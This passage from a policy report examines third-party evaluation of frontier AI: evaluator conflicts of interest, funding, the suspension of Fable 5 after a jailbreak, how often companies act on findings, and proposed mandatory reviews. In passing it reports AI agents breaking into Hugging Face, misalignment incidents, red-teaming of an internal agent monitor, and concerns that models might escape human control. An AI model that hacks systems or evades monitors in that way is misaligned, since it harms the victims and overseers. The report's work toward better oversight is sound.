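METR has published unwelcome findings about a company it relies on for access, for example in its May 2026 review and its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Even in October, when Anthropic still had a veto, Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its feedback, one of which improved their method.

These cases show that an evaluator can resist the pressure, but outsiders can't tell how often evaluators give in, because they never see the objections that evaluators decide not to make. In both the May and November reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low, and it may well have been right. But criticising a company's argument while accepting its conclusion does the company much less harm than finding that the risk is high, especially just before a launch. No evaluator has yet published a finding of high risk about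 a model whose developer wanted to release it and could have stopped publication.

### Which of Gujarat's rules would suit AI

Central payment needs no new law. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and they may all prefer lenient evaluators. If an independent board both chose and paid the evaluators, the fund would come closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested.

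Rechecks would also be easy to start, because a second group could rescore a random fifth of an evaluator's transcripts without access to the model. The results of rerunning the tests would be harder to interpret, because honest evaluators can disagree widely over scoring, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges used the same instruments and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was much more suspicious than it would be between AI evaluators.

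Paying evaluators for accuracy requires knowing the right answer, which they may never learn for rare catastrophic risks. Some tests can avoid this problem by creating cases where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Secretly altering a factory's chimney would be awkward, but a developer can train a model to have a hidden flaw. A government institute could commission such models, mix them with ordinary ones and pay evaluators more for finding the planted flaws without raising false alarms. This would measure skill as well as honesty, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

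Random assignment is difficult because few groups are qualified. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. A random draw for a test of deception might include only two or three organisations, but it would still prevent the company from dropping the harshest one.

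A company could agree to a random draw and then withdraw when it disliked the result, so a regulator would eventually have to enforce this rule. Gujarat's regulator told each factory which auditor to use, and a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Even so, roughly three in ten factories in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that they had to. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should obtain outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but a developer can still look for a sympathetic one.

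Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, but this proposal would also expose those organisations to penalties. Legally required audits aren't always useful. CDT points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

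### Remedies and their cost in time

Disclosure is the fastest remedy for conflicts of interest. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy on them takes up about a page, whereas AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages. An evaluator could keep a public register of its funders, credits, past employers and discussions about jobs, and link to it from each report. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and readers may not know how much to discount a finding. METR says it tries to mitigate conflicts first and discloses those that remain. Disclosure may be all a small organisation can do if the person with the conflict is the only one with the right expertise.

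Stricter rules on who can evaluate would slow evaluations down further. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. If evaluators barred recent AI company employees for 48 months, the period in *PNAS*'s disclosure rule, they would lose many of the people who best understand how current models work. Barring them only from work on their former employer would probably be better. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. A large consulting firm could easily fail that test by building products on the model it evaluates, while a small nonprofit would pass but might lack the staff to finish before a launch.

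| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Cost in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of money and jobs | Hidden conflicts | Hours, then small updates | The conflicts remain |
| Pooled fund | Fees and credits | Months to set up; little afterwards if contracts are ready | Companies may control the fund |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Days or weeks for a new team to learn the systems | Few qualified groups; companies can refuse |
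| Company may request cuts but not veto the report | Approval of text | Days, if there is a deadline | Cuts may remove the best evidence |
| Several evaluators at once | Dependence on one group's judgement | Little if they work in parallel | More work for the company's staff; shared funders |
| Rechecks after publication | Careless or slanted results | None before launch | Companies must keep old versions available |

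Insurers might be better customers for evaluations than AI companies. Brundage and colleagues note that an insurer has a strong financial interest in measuring a risk accurately, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. This applies only to risks the insurer covers, so an insurer whose policies exclude catastrophic AI losses has little reason to pay anyone to estimate them.

Giving evaluators the right to publish without a company veto could save time, because they would no longer have to negotiate over wording. The company could have five working days to identify dangerous details and correct factual errors. The evaluator would then publish with any disputed passages blacked out, and a neutral expert could rule on those passages later. The public would get the main conclusion within a week, and the company could not delay it by prolonging the argument.

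Using several evaluators at once would reduce the harm if one of them were captured, and it needn't delay a launch if they work in parallel. But a second evaluation is less useful if both groups receive money from the same donors, recruit from the same companies and run the same kind of test. When a model's release depends on the result, a company could pair a specialist nonprofit with a government institute. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money, so it can work without developers' fees or foundation grants. However, it needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and a government that wants AI investment may be reluctant to quarrel with the company.

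## What happens when a check finds a problem

Evaluators can't make a company act on their reports, even if they resist all pressure to soften them. Before a launch, the company itself almost always decides whether a finding justifies a delay. Governments have begun to intervene, but so far they have done more to make companies hire evaluators than to make them act on the findings.

### From private notice to publication

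An evaluator that finds a problem normally tells the company first, sometimes only days before the launch. The evaluator can withhold its verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, but at this point only the company can postpone the release.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee formally accountable for the company's response when a check finds a problem. They would send unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the most serious ones eventually to a government. A board can delay a launch if the company's rules give it that power, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Companies can also fail to act on warnings from their own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers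 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The company can repair a flaw by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting who gets access. It can wait until the repair is ready or launch while still working on it. Companies sometimes slow down by choice. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. Each company decided for itself how much to slow down and when to speed up again.

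After a company fixes a problem, the evaluator needs to test again, because a filter that blocks the reported prompt may miss a reworded one. The retest requires renewed access, which the company can refuse. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous embedded work partly because it would let evaluators test whether repairs to such systems work.

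Publication usually comes at or after launch, too late to delay the release, but it can still lead others to act. Customers may leave, and Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. A government may also restrict the model, as happened to Claude Fable 5.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the order to talks with Amazon's chief executive.

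The government acted quickly, without systematically evaluating how serious the jailbreak was. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, so the public could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw or officials had decided it mattered less than they first thought. Sexton also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order.

### How often companies respond in public

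The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines whether companies usually act on outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which Casper and colleagues classified 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 findings met them.

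They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

The study counts a company as not having responded if it quietly repaired a flaw, or if it announced a new filter without crediting the people who had shown it was needed. The study therefore can't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. If they had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, the true response rate would be 57%, but the study would still report 14%. Companies have some decent reasons for silence, such as security, and a flaw in a model that is about to be replaced may not be worth repairing. Companies had also had little time to respond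 to findings from the summer of 2026.

Other limitations could make the companies look better than they deserve. The study covers only published reports, so it leaves out findings that evaluators shared privately or companies withheld. It could also count a mitigation that nobody had retested.

Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which both call for more outside checking. Other researchers might define a "proportionate" response differently, but even a much more generous definition would probably leave most findings without a response that outsiders could trace. The 86% is best read as a measure of how rarely the public can learn what happened after a warning.

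Governments responded in public slightly more often than companies did. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Governments' limited response is less surprising than the companies', since lawmakers rarely pass a rule because of one flaw in one model.

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if formal rules covered access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Such rules need not give the checker power to issue orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can only make recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Department of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply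 in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI company under a similar rule could still reject a finding, but the public would know that it had.

### Duties and pledges so far

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", according to the text Charnock and colleagues quote. The European Commission's powers apply whether or not a company signs. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before launching a model in the EU.

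The Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law. An auditor could find that a company had complied without finding that its models were safe. A yearly audit would also cover many models only after their successors had been released.

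Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord leaves room for a later law, with a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

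The accord originally had no dates. A government task force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December, it agreed on a timetable with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee.

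The auditor's work has no deadline, which means a company could meet every deadline set for it before its auditor had examined anything. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, so an auditor hired on 31 December will probably have little to tell a board committee that meets a month later.

The US government also reviews some models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". Outsiders know little about how the review works. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little of the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Passing such a review can't reassure a company's customers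 much, since they don't know what the reviewers looked for.

### Proposals for mandatory checks

Sexton wants Congress to require review before release and ban the release of any model that fails. The reviewer could be CAISI or government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would rely on private IVOs. An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model should be released before it reaches the public. The emergency power helps only if an IVO notices the danger in time and is confident enough to call it imminent.

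*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving an IVO's full report, including confidential material, to both the company and the body that oversees IVOs, so that someone outside the company can hold it to any corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of the result, what the evaluation covered and its limitations. Sharing the full report would solve part of the problem in Casper's study, because the overseer could confirm a repair that the company had good reason not to publicise.

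OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should be able to stop a launch. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals the two companies published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator cannot block deployment. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that those tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On 12 June, two days after that article appeared, the government suspended Fable 5 without any such tests.

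The industry might also run its own body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers and can fine or expel its members, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version without similar powers would mainly produce more test results. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but few companies would want to show them an unreleased model.

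*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They do not rate how safe the company is.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
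| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers who now see only the word "audit". An accord signatory could satisfy its pledge with an AAL-1 audit, but customers would know from the label that the auditor had relied mostly on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues also want full reports to go to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, even when the public gets a redacted version. The levels give the auditor no power over a launch, though a law or a customer's contract could require a certain level before a model goes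 into use.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed the broadest set of legal duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The power to block training matters because most other proposals take effect at launch, when a company's staff may already have been using a dangerous model for months.

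### Objections and replies

Critics of mandatory review worry first about delay. Sexton, who supports it, concedes that frontier models come out every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. But a review of fixed length need not reduce the number of models released. If every model waited four weeks, a company that finishes one every ten weeks would still release one every ten weeks, just four weeks later. Delay becomes serious when reviewers can't keep up. If one team needed 12 weeks per model and a new model arrived every ten, the fifth model would wait eight weeks before its review started.

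The reviewers' budget matters as much as the length of the review. CAISI has $15 million a year, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million. He also suggests letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first and setting a time limit on any decision to block it.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) answers the charge that scrutiny stifles innovation by arguing that people must trust AI before they adopt it widely. It cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey suggests that trust is low, but doesn't show that independent tests would raise it.

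People who fear politicised decisions can point to the Fable 5 order. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's relationship with the Department of War broke down. Licensing private auditors is meant to insulate these decisions from politics, but under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still issue any order. Published criteria and written reasons would probably protect companies better, whoever does the testing. They would also let a company with a similar model predict how the government would treat it.

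"Regulatory capture" can mean that leading companies write rules that burden their competitors, or that regulators become too friendly with the companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, similarly describes the plan as Amodei asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the company winning the race should decide how to regulate it.

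This concern has some merit, but Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too, and the company has offered some evidence of good faith. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes letting Congress override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal. A company that only wanted weak rules would have little reason to ask for this. Legislators can also reduce the burden on smaller competitors by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

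The worry about enforcers seems harder to answer. Sexton warns that badly designed independent verification organizations (IVOs), paid by the companies they audit, could approve those companies' claims without properly checking them. An industry-run body would face an even greater risk of this.

Every proposal faces a shortage of expertise. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. She proposes a network of independent institutes funded by public and philanthropic money. More money would help with staff and computers, but it can't immediately produce methods that don't exist yet. Cotra thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A compulsory test of hacking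 ability could start much sooner than a compulsory test of whether a model would try to escape.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that they let companies continue until someone else proves a model dangerous, when companies should have to prove it safe. Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof toward companies. But with current methods, no company could prove that its model almost never misbehaves, so a strict version of the rule would stop frontier releases. People who expect catastrophe would see that as a reason to adopt it. Most legislators would probably settle for a lower standard of proof, which they would have to define.

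Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include a way to report failed checks to the right outsiders and an obligation for companies to fix what testers find. Most duties and pledges so far cover hiring and access but omit that obligation.

### Who has a deadline

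In the table, a dash means that the provision described above sets no deadline.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Deadline for the checker | Deadline for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on reviews of risk reports | Company policy | 30-day target for public comments | – |
| EU Code, outside evaluation | Voluntary to sign | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | State law | – | Retain an auditor every year |
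| White House accord | Pledge | – | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; adopt internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk | – |
| Charnock and colleagues' embedded assessments | Proposal | Public report at least every quarter | Follow-up report, with no date |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | – | – |
| Industry standards body | Under discussion | – | – |
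| Amodei's plan | Proposal | – | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next |

The EU Code's 20 business days are the minimum period of access for an evaluator, not a deadline. None of the provisions in the table sets a deadline for a company to answer an outsider's finding, repair the flaw or allow a retest. A rule could require the company to answer in writing within 30 days, either naming the repair or explaining why it won't make one. If attackers could use the flaw, the company could send its answer to a regulator first.

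If only the checker has a deadline, a company could use up the time by handing over evidence slowly. The European Medicines Agency avoids this in its ordinary drug reviews by pausing the deadline while a company prepares its answers. An AI evaluator could pause its deadline in the same way, and the company would have to delay the launch by the same amount of time.
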